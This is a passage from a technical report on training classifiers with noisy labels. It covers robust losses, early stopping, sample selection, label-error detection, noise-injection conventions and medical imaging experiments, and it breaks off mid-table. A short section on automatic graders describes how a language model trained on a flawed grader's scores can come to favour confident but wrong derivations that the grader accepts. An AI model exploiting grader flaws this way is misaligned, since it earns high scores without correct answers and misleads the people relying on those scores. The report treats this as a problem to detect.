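With the log loss, the network pays most attention to the labels it finds least plausible. With the other two, it nearly ignores them.

For symmetric noise, the robustness of 1 − p follows from a short calculation. Summed over all K possible labels, this loss is always K − 1, whatever the network predicts. Averaged over the random flips, the loss is therefore

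(1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · (1 − p) + ρ

where p is now the probability of the true class. As long as the factor in front is positive, the prediction that is best for clean labels is also best for noisy ones.

This robustness has two drawbacks. Correct labels that are hard to fit also have little effect on training, which slows learning. And the network's predicted probabilities no longer match the label probabilities. At q = 0.7, the best prediction, 0.99, has an entropy of about 0.05 nats, a tenth of the true label uncertainty. This doesn't matter for predicting the true class, but it makes the output useless for estimating label noise.

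Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, give uncertain examples somewhere else to go. They add an extra output, the drainage node, to the network's ordinary classes. With pₜ for the probability of the observed label, p_d for that of the drainage node and p_J for all other classes together, their loss is

ℓ = log(1 + α(p_d + p_J)/pₜ + βp_J/p_d)

where α and β are adjustable weights. Suppose both are 1 and the network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.01. If it puts 0.98 on "dog" and 0.01 on the drainage node, the loss is 5.29. If it swaps those two numbers, the loss falls to 4.61. An image that doesn't fit its label therefore tends to move toward the drainage node. To classify a new image, one can leave out that node and rescale the other probabilities.

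Taha and colleagues compared seven losses. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, the log loss reached 42.4% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 57.1% and drainage 60.6%. The advantage of robust losses was less consistent on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the labels in selected classes were changed to a similar class, the log loss reached 82.5%, ahead of generalized cross-entropy at 80.6% but behind drainage at 84.7%. The log loss did well here partly because Taha and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to it, which reduces overfitting.

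### Stopping early and keeping early predictions

The simplest way to avoid memorization is to stop training before it happens. In the linear model above, stopping anywhere between about t = 0.05 and t = 0.47 works. The output for a dog photograph is then near 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.8. Early stopping therefore preserves both the correct class and the uncertainty about the label.

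It is hard to know when to stop training. If the flips are symmetric, a held-out set with noisy labels is enough in principle, because agreement with those labels rises and falls with accuracy on the true classes. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Kuan Zhang, Chi Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a measure that needs no held-out set. It is called label wave, and it counts how many predictions change from one epoch to the next. They keep the network from the point where this count first stops falling and starts to rise.

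Early-learning regularization lets training continue but ties the network to its earlier predictions. For each training example it stores a running average t of the predicted probabilities, and it adds a term to the log loss:

ℓ = −ln p(ỹ) + λ · ln(1 − Σₖ pₖtₖ)

When the current prediction p agrees with the average t, the sum is large and the added term is strongly negative, which lowers the loss. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network has so far given "dog" a probability of 0.9, the log loss pushes the logit for "dog" down with a strength of 0.9, while the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.4λ. At λ = 3 the upward push is 1.2, which exceeds 0.9, so the network keeps predicting "dog".

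In experiments by Kuan Zhang and colleagues, this method raised a pretrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise from 41.1% to 73.9%. But it can only preserve early predictions, so if the network misclassified an image from the start, the added term pushes it to keep that prediction even when the label is correct.

Dropout also slows memorization. Arpit and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, it made networks worse at fitting noise without making them worse on real data. Goel and Chen, in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, applied dropout in every layer during both training and testing. With 35% noise added to the training labels, these networks were more accurate on held-out images than ordinary ones on all three datasets. They also used fewer of their units. On handwritten digits, 51% of the units in one layer barely responded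 to any image, compared with 9% in the ordinary network. Goel and Chen suggest that this sparsity reduces the network's capacity to memorize.

They classify label noise as aleatoric uncertainty, except for artificial noise that a trained model adds to the labels of images that are hard for it to classify, which they call epistemic. By the definitions used here, that noise is still aleatoric if the label flips are random given the image.

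### Selecting low-loss examples

Networks fit wrong labels late in training, so mislabeled examples have higher losses early on. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, a dog photograph has a loss of 0.22 nats when labeled "dog" and 1.61 when labeled "cat". Once the network has memorized the labels, both losses are close to zero, so they no longer differ much. Selection methods therefore pick low-loss examples during training and train the network mainly on those.

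One danger is that a network selects its own mistakes. If it wrongly believes that an image matches its label, it keeps the image, trains on it and becomes more certain. Co-teaching reduces this self-confirmation by training two networks side by side. For each small batch of examples:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest losses. The share it picks starts at 100% and falls to about 1 − ρ over the first epochs.
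3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one picked.

The two networks start from different random weights, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They may still misclassify the same images, because both learn from the same noisy dataset.

A later method, DivideMix, also trains two networks but doesn't need a fixed share. It fits two bell curves to the losses and treats an example as clean if it more likely belongs to the curve with the lower mean. It discards the labels of the rest but keeps their images as unlabeled data. DivideMix takes a lot of computing power. In a comparison by Kuan Zhang and colleagues, it took 1,596 seconds per epoch, while their own single-network method took 458.

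Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, avoid self-confirmation by leaving the selection to a model that has never seen the noisy labels. They use CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts and can estimate how well a written description fits an image. A language model first writes descriptions of each class, including typical features such as color or habitat. In its simplest form, the method keeps an example if

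P(ỹ | x) / maxₖ P(k | x) ≥ 1

that is, if CLIP considers the observed label the most likely class. In a set of web images, Feng and colleagues found pictures that an ordinary network had accepted as "tench", a fish, because their colors or textures resembled those of real tench photographs. CLIP rejected them.

The selection is then limited by how well CLIP recognizes the classes. Kuan Zhang and colleagues tested DeFT, another method that relies on CLIP, and found it weaker where classes are hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels changed to similar classes, DeFT reached 69.9%, compared with 78.2% for their own method. With instance-dependent noise, the two methods scored almost the same.

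### Finding wrong labels

Nobody can predict which label will be flipped, but a flipped label is often recognizable afterwards. If a clear photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", anyone who can recognize a dog knows the label is wrong.

Confident learning, developed by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, is a widely used way to do this automatically:

1. Split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a network trained on the others, so that no network judges a label it could have memorized.
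2. For each class j, compute a threshold, which is the average predicted probability of j among the examples labeled j.
3. Count the examples labeled i whose predicted probability of another class j reaches that class's threshold. From these counts, estimate how many examples of class j carry the label i.
4. For each pair of classes, flag that many examples, starting with those where the probability of j exceeds that of i by the most.

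The thresholds make the method work even though the networks have learned from noisy labels. At a flip rate of 0.2, a well-trained network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for photographs of dogs and 0.2 for photographs of cats. Four fifths of the photographs labeled "dog" show dogs, so the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", the network still gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the method correctly counts the label as an error.

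Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether better uncertainty estimates improve this procedure. They replaced the single prediction with the average of five made with dropout switched on. One variant also requires the average prediction to have low entropy before counting an example as an error. They changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels in four image datasets, mostly to similar classes, and checked which of these errors each method found.

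The table gives averages over the three noise levels. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags). The last three columns show test accuracy after training on all the data or only on the unflagged examples.

| Dataset | F1, confident learning | F1, dropout and entropy | Accuracy, all data | After confident learning | After dropout and entropy |
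|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 69.5% | 83.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.8% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.3% | 43.8% | 59.9% | 55.5% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from flagging fewer correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% noise, 2,500 of the 50,000 labels were wrong. Confident learning flagged 6,820 labels, about a third of them correctly. The variant with dropout and entropy flagged 3,862, more than half of them correctly, and missed only slightly more errors.

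The results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, show how removal can backfire. At 5% noise, confident learning flagged 31,669 of the 100,000 images, including about 4,100 of the 5,000 mislabeled ones, so removing them also took more than 27,000 correctly labeled images out of the training set. Cleaning could also add little accuracy, because accuracy without it was about 60% at all three noise levels. Across the four datasets, detection worked better where the network classified better to begin with, so it is least reliable on difficult tasks, where people might need it most.

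### Hard examples and wrong labels

Most false alarms occur because the network can give the observed label a low probability when an example is correctly labeled but difficult, just as it does when the label is wrong. If a training set contains only a few photographs of a rare dog breed, the network's predictions for them may be uncertain even though every label is right. This uncertainty is epistemic, so removing the photographs makes it worse.

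*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes data augmentation as one of two remedies. Augmentation creates extra training examples by slightly changing existing images, for instance by cropping or rotating them. With more examples of a rare breed, the network's confidence in the correct label should rise. If the network is unsure because the image fits several classes, more examples won't raise its confidence.

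The other remedy combines several measurements, which George and colleagues call probes. Suppose two photographs are labeled "dog", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.1 for each. The first clearly shows a cat, so the remaining 0.9 goes to "cat", and the prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats. The second shows an unfamiliar breed of dog, so the network may spread its probability evenly over ten classes, which gives an entropy of 2.30 nats. Entropy can distinguish the two cases even though confidence in the label is the same, which is also why the entropy condition helped Jakubik and colleagues. Entropy fails when a rare dog looks so much like a cat that the network gives "cat" a high probability.

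Kuan Zhang and colleagues use the history of the predictions instead. They count how often the network's prediction differed from the observed label over T epochs:

W(x) = Σₜ 1[fₜ(x) ≠ ỹ]

For an easy photograph, this count stays near zero if the label is correct and is close to T if it is wrong. Hard photographs fall in between because the network's predictions for them keep changing. Their method, called IDO, uses this count to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and how difficult each image is, then weights the training loss by these estimates. The count also stays more reliable than the current loss once memorization begins. With 40% instance-dependent noise, they varied how long the network trained before the method first used either measurement. When this period increased from one epoch to eight, final accuracy fell from 78.2% to 68.8% with the loss, but only from 82.7% to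 81.5% with the count.

Even a good ranking of suspicious labels doesn't show what score should separate the right labels from the wrong ones. To choose a cutoff, a researcher can assign a random sample of images to an invented class, which makes their labels wrong by design, and look at the scores they receive. This works if real errors receive similar scores.

George and colleagues tested methods for detecting wrong labels on 19 text and tabular datasets, most of them with two classes. The labels came from simple rules written by experts, and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. Correcting the most suspicious 10% of labels usually improved the final classifier. Automatically removing suspicious examples helped only if the researchers chose the cutoff on a validation set with clean labels. With a noisy validation set, removing nothing usually appeared to be best.

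Log loss helps explain this. Suppose cleaning works perfectly, and the classifier then gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on every example. On a validation set with a flip rate of 0.2, its average loss is 0.93 nats. A classifier trained without cleaning that gives the true class a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50 nats, so it scores better on the noisy validation set because it predicts the noise. George and colleagues point out that a team with enough clean labels to choose a cutoff might do better to train on them.

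They also found that most detectors removed examples of rare classes more often than examples of common ones, and that a detector's results on random flips did not indicate how well it would do on the expert rules' mistakes.

### Learning a noise level for each input

Another family of methods keeps all the labels and has the network estimate how noisy they are for each input. Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, apply one to satellite data, where a picture of mixed farmland is harder to label than a picture of forest. The method uses the random logits introduced earlier, with a mean f_c(x) and a standard deviation σ_c(x) for each class c, and draws S versions of them:

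u_c = f_c(x) + σ_c(x) · μ_c, with μ_c drawn from a standard normal distribution

The predicted probability is the average of softmax(u/τ) over these draws, where τ is a tuned temperature. The variance of the draws is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Only the last layer involves random draws, so the method adds little computation.

The training data does not mark which inputs have noisy labels, but the network learns to give them a larger σ because this lowers the loss on wrong labels. Suppose there are two classes, the flip rate is 0.2, and the mean logit for "dog" is 4 above that for "cat". Without random draws, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and has an average loss of 0.82 nats. If the difference between the logits has a standard deviation of 4, the average probability of "dog" is about 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.50, close to the lowest possible at this flip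 rate. For inputs with reliable labels, a large σ would only raise the loss.

However, the network could reach almost the same probability with σ = 0 by reducing the difference between the means from 4 to about 1.5. The labels for a single kind of photograph aren't enough to determine which solution is right, so the value of σ depends partly on the network's design and on how it learned. Training also gives a network that has memorized its labels no incentive to produce a large σ for them. Kondylatos and colleagues report better predictions than standard networks on most of their datasets, which supports using the method but doesn't establish that σ measures the true noise.

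### Results on CIFAR-100N

The comparison uses CIFAR-100N, where human annotators got about 40% of the training labels wrong. The first two groups of results come from Taha and colleagues and from Kuan Zhang and colleagues. The last row shows the linear classifier on DINOv2 features described earlier.

| Network | Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | Log loss | 48.2% |
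| | Generalized cross-entropy | 51.2% |
| | Drainage | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | Log loss | 56.8% |
| | Early-learning regularization | 69.2% |
| | DivideMix | 72.9% |
| | IDO | 73.6% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | Early-learning regularization | 79.0% |
| | IDO | 81.4% |
| DINOv2 features | Linear classifier, log loss | 83.2% |

When the whole network learns from the noisy labels, special training methods help, improving the pretrained ResNet-50 by up to 17 percentage points. But the choice of network matters as much as the choice among the better methods. Early-learning regularization on the larger ViT-B/16 beats every method on ResNet-50, and a plain linear classifier on good features beats all of these. The rows differ in network size and pretraining data, so they don't measure the effect of pretraining alone. The linear classifier's result does fit the account of memorization above,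 since a linear classifier on fixed features has far fewer weights for memorizing individual labels.

### Preference labels and automatic graders

Wrong labels also affect the training of language models. George and colleagues mention crowdsourced human feedback as one source of such labels, and note that annotators differ in how reliably they follow guidelines. In a common setup, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer such that

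P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. A reward model should then score A higher by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If a fifth of the recorded choices are flipped at random, A is preferred in only 74% of them, and the learned difference shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The model still ranks A above B, but by too small a margin.

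As with image labels, you can't work out the flip rate from disagreement alone. Annotators who each make mistakes a fifth of the time on clear-cut pairs agree exactly as often as annotators who make no mistakes but whose tastes are split 80 to 20. Asking the same people again later can help separate mistakes from differences in taste, since mistakes should change from one occasion to the next while tastes should mostly persist.

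An automatic grader, such as a program that marks answers as correct or incorrect, produces class-dependent noise if its errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Let it reject a share ρ₊ of correct answers and accept a share ρ₋ of wrong ones. A language model that is right with probability a then receives an average score of

ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · a

With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.05, an improvement of 10 percentage points in accuracy raises the score by 8.5 points. The noise makes progress harder to detect, but a more accurate model still scores higher on average.

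Errors that depend on the form of an answer are more dangerous. Suppose the same grader accepts 95% of wrong answers that contain a long, confident derivation. Those answers score 0.95 on average, higher than the 0.90 for correct answers without one. In ordinary classification, the share of training images affected by such a flaw is fixed, as with the agency's logo. But a language model trained on the grader's scores writes the answers being graded, so training can make the flawed cases increasingly common. More training of the same kind then increases the harm. The remedy is to check a sample of high-scoring answers by other means.

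## Injecting random flips: procedures and conventions

Much of the evidence above comes from clean datasets to which researchers added label noise. In a dataset with real noise, nobody knows the true class of every example or exactly how uncertain a model should be about the next label. Researchers who start with clean labels can keep them as a record of the true classes, choose the flip rate, and calculate the entropy that the flips add. The images stay the same, so any change in a model's behavior comes from the labels.

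Adding noise to the inputs gives less control over the resulting uncertainty, because the same setting can add almost none or a great deal, depending on how far apart the classes lie. Sáez's *Noise Models for Classification Datasets*, a package for the statistics language R, includes procedures for corrupting either labels or inputs. One procedure adds random numbers to a chosen share of each measurement's values, by default with a standard deviation of a fifth of the measurement's range. Suppose a measurement runs from 0 to 1 and the procedure changes every value. If one class lies at 0 and the other at 1, the best possible classifier then misclassifies 0.6% of examples. If nearly all of one class lies at 0.4 and nearly all of the other at 0.6, it misclassifies about 31%.

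Input noise can also add the wrong kind of uncertainty. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, blurred test images to evaluate estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because their networks had trained only on sharp ones. Blurring the training images too would permanently remove detail, which adds aleatoric uncertainty about the true class, and would probably make the remaining detail harder to learn. Label flips also make learning harder when data is limited, but the entropy they add is known in advance.

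### Four procedures

The rules below take the true class y of an example and return its observed label. In the first three, the label stays y if no flip occurs.

```
symmetric(y):   with probability ρ, return a random class other than y
pair(y):        if y has a partner, return the partner with probability ρ
superclass(y):  with probability ρ, return the next class in y's group
matrix(y):      return class j with probability T[y][j]

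for each training example i:
    observed[i] = rule(true[i])
```

The matrix rule covers the other three, because each corresponds to a particular transition matrix T. To draw a label from a row of T, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the row's entries in order, and chooses the label whose entry first brings the sum above that number. In Gala's matrix, the row for docks has 0.6 for "dock" and 0.4 for "rock", so a number below 0.6 gives "dock" and a higher one gives "rock".

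Pair flips simulate confusion between similar classes. Experiments on CIFAR-10 usually use the pairs from Patrini and colleagues, such as truck to automobile and deer to horse. Superclass flips are common on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five. Each class flips to the next one in its group, and the last flips to the first.

The stated rate applies only to the classes that have a partner, and researchers don't all use the same pairs. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) flips cats to dogs and dogs to cats, while Taha and colleagues flip only cats to dogs. The table compares designs with a stated rate of 40%, assuming clear images.

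| Design | Classes affected | Overall flip rate | Average label entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs, cats to dogs only | 4 of 10 | 16% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, cats and dogs both ways | 5 of 10 | 20% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, next class in the group | 100 of 100 | 40% | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 10 of 10 | 40% | 1.55 |

The direction of the flips matters most when the flip rate is near 50%. If half of all cats and half of all dogs get the other label, the labels no longer distinguish the two classes. If half of the cats are labeled "dog" but every dog keeps its label, a method that knows the flip probabilities can still tell the classes apart.

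Kotelevskii and Panov added pair swaps to CIFAR because the original datasets contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty to detect. In CIFAR-10 they randomly swapped labels between classes 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 2 and 5. In the usual numbering, these are automobile and horse, cat and ship, and bird and dog. Few people would confuse a cat with a ship, so nearly all the label uncertainty in these classes comes from the swaps. The other four classes remain clean for comparison. In CIFAR-100 they swapped ten pairs, which affects 20% of the classes instead of 60%, so the same swap probability would add a third as much entropy on average. They list the pairs but not the swap probability, so the added entropy could be anything up to 0.69 nats for each affected class.

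A full matrix can combine several kinds of noise. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) mixes 20% symmetric flips with 20% flips to one particular class. With five classes, a label stays correct with probability 0.60, is flipped to that particular class with probability 0.25, and is flipped to each of the other three with probability 0.05.

The matrix can also come from a classifier's mistakes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) trains a network, counts its confusions in a matrix C, and keeps the flip rate fixed while distributing the flips according to

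P(ỹ = b | y = a) = ρ · exp(C_ab) / Σₖ exp(C_ak), summed over k ≠ a

The result depends heavily on the units of C. Suppose a network mistakes 10% of cats for dogs and 0.5% for each of the other eight classes. If C contains these shares, the exponentials are all close to 1, and only 12% of the flipped cats become dogs, barely more than the 11% that symmetric noise would give. If C contains counts out of 1,000 cats, almost all of the flipped cats become dogs. Dividing each entry by the sum of the row's mistakes would give 71%, which is the share of the network's mistakes on cats that are dogs.

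The name of a noise procedure can be misleading. Sáez calls noise "symmetric" when it selects examples regardless of their class, even if it then changes each selected label to the next class in a list. Under this report's definitions, that noise is class-dependent.

### Two conventions for symmetric noise

In some experiments, a picked example gets a random label from all K classes, including its own. The share of examples picked is the selection rate (γ). A picked example keeps its label with probability 1/K, so the flip rate is

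ρ = γ(K − 1)/K

On ten classes, picking 40% of the examples makes 36% of the labels wrong. Other experiments draw only from the K − 1 wrong classes, and then 40% of the labels are wrong. The gap is largest when there are few classes:

| Number of classes | Wrong labels if 40% of examples draw from all classes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 39.6% |

Both conventions are in current use. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) draws new labels from all classes but converts the result and reports the flip rate. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) and *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* also draw from all classes but report the selection rate. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* draws only from the wrong classes.

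At high noise rates, whether the random draw includes the true class can change the difficulty of a benchmark considerably. With noise rate γ and K classes, drawing from all classes turns the clean probabilities p into (1 − γ)p + γ/K, so the lead of the true class shrinks by the factor 1 − γ. With ten classes and "80% noise", a clear image keeps a lead of 0.2 under this convention, but only 0.11 if the draw excludes the true class. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so excluding the true class requires about 3.2 times as much data at the same stated rate.

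At a 100% noise rate, labels carry no information if the replacements are drawn from all classes. If they are drawn only from the wrong classes, every label is wrong, so each one still rules out a class. With only two classes, that is enough to identify the true class.

Two surveys, *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) and *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), call the two conventions for symmetric noise "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", depending on whether the replacement label can be the true class. For both conventions, the surveys give the probability of each replacement label as the stated noise rate divided by K − 1, where K is the number of classes. The divisor for symm-inc should be K, because otherwise the probabilities in each row of the transition matrix add up to more than one.

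Shuffling is a different procedure again. Sáez's "exchange" noise picks a share of the examples, splits them into two groups, and gives each example the label of one in the other group. This keeps the number of labels per class exactly the same. If πₖ is the share of class k in the dataset, the flip rate is approximately

ρ = γ(1 − Σ πₖ²)

With ten equally common classes and 40% of the examples picked, the share of labels that change is again 36%. The results differ when the classes are unequal. The next table assumes that 40% of the examples are picked from a dataset with two classes, one of which makes up 90% of the examples.

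| New label for a picked example | Flip rate | Share labeled as the rare class | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other class | 40% | 42% | 14% |
| Either class at random | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Shuffled among picked examples | 7.2% | 10% | 64% |

Shuffling also produces class-dependent noise here, because it mislabels 36% of the rare class but only 4% of the common one.

### Exact counts, redrawn flips and seeds

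A program can either flip each label independently or pick an exact number of examples to flip, as Sáez's procedures do. The difference is negligible on a large dataset. With 50,000 examples and a flip rate of 0.3, independent flips produce an actual rate within about 0.4 percentage points of the target 95% of the time. With 200 examples, that margin grows to about 6 points. Exact counts are therefore safer for small datasets, preferably set within each class, since an exact total can still put too many flips in one class and too few in another.

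Whether labels are flipped once or again in every epoch affects what a network can memorize. If the flips are fixed, it can memorize that a particular photograph of a dog is labeled "cat". If they are redrawn, the label is "dog" in some epochs and "cat" in others, so there is no fixed mistake to memorize. At a flip rate of 0.2, the majority of 13 draws is right 99% of the time, so 13 epochs provide enough information to identify the true class of nearly every training image. Redrawn flips therefore imitate a dataset with many annotators per photograph. They can occur by accident if the flipping code runs every time the program loads an image.

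On average, redrawing has the same effect as training on soft labels that contain the probabilities in T. For symmetric noise, this is the same as label smoothing, a technique that takes a share r of the probability away from the given label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. Flips drawn from all classes with selection rate γ correspond to r = γ, so with two classes a flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to r = 0.4. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) uses this relation to adjust smoothing for noise. If the rate r* works best on clean two-class labels, the best rate at flip rate ρ is

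(r* − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)

When r* is 0.4 and ρ is 0.2, the best smoothing rate is zero because the flips already provide enough smoothing. With more noise, the best rate becomes negative, which pushes the labels beyond certainty to counteract the flips.

Every method in a comparison should get the same flips, which requires a fixed random seed for the noise, separate from the seed for the network's starting weights. Repeating the experiment with several noise seeds shows how much the result depends on which examples are mislabeled. Assigning each example one random number between 0 and 1, and flipping its label if that number is below the noise rate ρ, also helps. The examples mislabeled at 10% noise are then also mislabeled at 20%, so differences between noise levels don't come from a different choice of examples.

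For an ensemble, the tester has to decide whether all members train on the same noisy copy of the dataset. If each member gets its own flips, the ensemble as a whole is trained on several labels per image, and its members may disagree because they have memorized different label errors. With a real dataset, all members would train on the same label errors.

### Noise in validation and test labels

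The simplest design adds noise only to the training set and measures accuracy on the true classes. When used to test probabilities, this design creates the mismatch described earlier, because a model that correctly gives a noisy label a probability of 0.8 seems underconfident when every test label is right. If the target is the observed label, the test set needs the same noise as the training set.

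That doesn't require flipping any test labels. For a clear test image of class i and a prediction q, the expected log loss is

−Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln qⱼ

This is the average over every possible flip, so it doesn't depend on a single random draw. With 10,000 test images, two classes and a flip rate of 0.2, a single draw can shift the average loss of a perfect model by about 0.006 nats either way. That is more than the whole epistemic term in the earlier example of nearly identical dog photographs, which was 0.005 nats after a hundred labels.

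Researchers also need to decide whether to add noise to the validation labels, which they use to choose settings. Clean validation labels give every method information that a user with only noisy data would lack. Taha and colleagues chose the weights in their loss at a single noise setting, using a random 20% validation split, and then reused them for the other kinds of noise on the same dataset. This is closer to practice than tuning separately for every noise level. Noise in the validation labels is a more serious issue for calibration, which depends on them directly. Penso therefore assumes that they are noisy and tests calibration methods on chest radiographs with several transition matrices.

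### Noise that was there before

Injected flips come on top of any mistakes already in the dataset. With two classes, an original flip rate ρ₀ and an injected rate ρ combine to

ρ₀ + ρ − 2ρ₀ρ

The last term accounts for wrong labels that the injection corrects. In general, if T₀ describes the original noise and T₁ the injected noise, and neither depends on the image, the combined matrix is T₀T₁. With many classes, hardly any flips correct a mistake. Volkov and colleagues found that 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. In a dataset with that error rate and 1,000 classes, injecting 20% symmetric noise brings the total to about 30%. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 1% of the test labels are wrong, so the original errors add little to the total.

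### Chest radiographs and CT scans

In medical datasets, one image often has a separate yes-or-no label for each possible finding, and most findings are rare. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, injected noise into the labels of 15,000 training radiographs with ten such findings. They flipped positive labels to negative at the stated noise rate, from 10% to 40%, and negative labels to positive at a quarter of that rate, and left the test labels unchanged. An eleventh label, "No finding", marks normal radiographs. They recomputed it after the flips so that no image was labeled both normal and diseased.

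The table shows how this affects a finding present in 5% of images. The last column assumes that the ten findings flip independently.

| Stated rate | Labels wrong overall | Positive labels that are correct | Normal radiographs that lose "No finding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 65% | 22% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 46% | 40% |
| 40% | 11.5% | 24% | 65% |

The stated rate therefore overstates the share of wrong labels but understates the damage to positive labels. Keeping the labels consistent also makes "No finding" easy to lose, since a single false finding removes it and each normal image has ten chances to get one. Leaving that label unchanged would have been worse in another way, because a network could have used the contradictions to detect the flips. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call the scheme asymmetric in their methods but symmetric in a caption and in their limitations, so a reader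 who relied on the name alone would reconstruct the wrong experiment.

The networks were compared by AUC, the probability that an image with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. A network that started from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, had the highest AUC on clean labels, 90.3%, but fell to 77.9% at the highest noise level. One that started from ordinary ImageNet training fell only from 86.4% to 80.7%. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test images, so they don't include the variation between different random draws of the flips.

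In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CT scans, using labels from a language model that read the radiologists' reports and marked each finding as present, absent or uncertain. They flipped the present and absent labels independently and at the same rate, which they varied from 0 to 100%, and kept the test set clean. The AUC fell from 0.856 without flips to 0.529 at 40% and 0.135 at 100%. The last figure is far below chance because the network learned from labels that were all inverted, apart from the uncertain ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.865, as good as training on clean labels. If they had replaced the selected labels with present or absent at random, with equal probability, 100% noise would have given an AUC of about 0.5.

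The result at 40% is near random partly because the finding is rare. When a finding is present in 5% of scans, flipping 40% of the labels in each class leaves only 7% of the positive labels correct, compared with 24% in the chest radiograph design.

Li and colleagues also reassigned the uncertain labels, which they otherwise left out of training. Marking all of them absent gave an AUC of 0.828, marking all of them present gave 0.785, and choosing at random gave 0.770. Marking a finding absent can only create false negatives, and marking it present only false positives. The percentages in these tests are the share of labels selected. How many labels become wrong depends on how many of the uncertain findings were actually present, which the tester doesn't know.

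The original labels had mistakes too. A radiologist checked 565 of them, in a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult sentences. Among the definite labels, the language model had missed 9.7% of the findings that were present and wrongly reported 2.2% of those that were absent. If these rates held for the whole dataset, injecting flips at a rate of 20% in both directions would produce total error rates of 26% for present findings and 21% for absent ones.

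### Checking the result

A mistake in the flipping code usually causes no error message, and the network trains anyway. A few checks catch most of the problems:

1. Save the true classes, the observed labels, the noise seed and the target matrix. Confirm that the images and their order haven't changed.
2. Recompute T. For each true class i, divide the number of examples labeled j by the number of examples in the class, nᵢ.
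3. Compare each entry with its target. The standard error is √(Tᵢⱼ(1 − Tᵢⱼ)/nᵢ) for independent flips.
4. Compute the entropy of each row of the target matrix and average over the classes in proportion to their frequency.
5. Check the validation and test labels in the same way, including those that should be clean.
6. Load the same example in two epochs and confirm that its label stays the same, unless redrawing is intended.
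7. With several labels per image, count impossible combinations, such as a disease together with "No finding".

For ten classes with 5,000 images each and symmetric noise at a flip rate of 0.3, the diagonal entries of the measured transition matrix should be 0.70 with a standard error of 0.006, and the others 0.033 with a standard error of 0.003. About four or five of the 90 off-diagonal entries should be more than two standard errors from the target by chance. The expected entropy of the noisy label given the original label is 1.27 nats.

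The size of a discrepancy often indicates its cause. A diagonal of 0.73 means examples picked for flipping could be assigned their original class, which lowers the entropy to 1.18 nats. A diagonal of 0.50 suggests the program applied the noise twice, for instance by overwriting the clean labels and then running again.

The entropy should come from the target matrix, because the recomputed matrix gives too low a value when classes are small. With 100 classes of 500 images each and the same flip rate, each wrong label appears only once or twice per class, and the recomputed entropy is about 0.1 nats too low.

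None of these checks shows whether the flips depend on the image. Noise concentrated on images near the border between two classes can give the same T as random flips, so the tester also has to compare flip rates between groups of images within a class.

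## Injecting noise by position in feature space: nearest neighbours, borders and clusters

Human labeling mistakes depend on the individual picture as well as its class, so a transition matrix can't fully reproduce them. Researchers imitate these mistakes using each example's position in a feature space, where similar examples lie close together.

Such a procedure has to choose which examples to relabel and which wrong label to give them. Either choice can be random or depend on position:

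| Procedure | Examples to relabel | New label |
|---|---|---|
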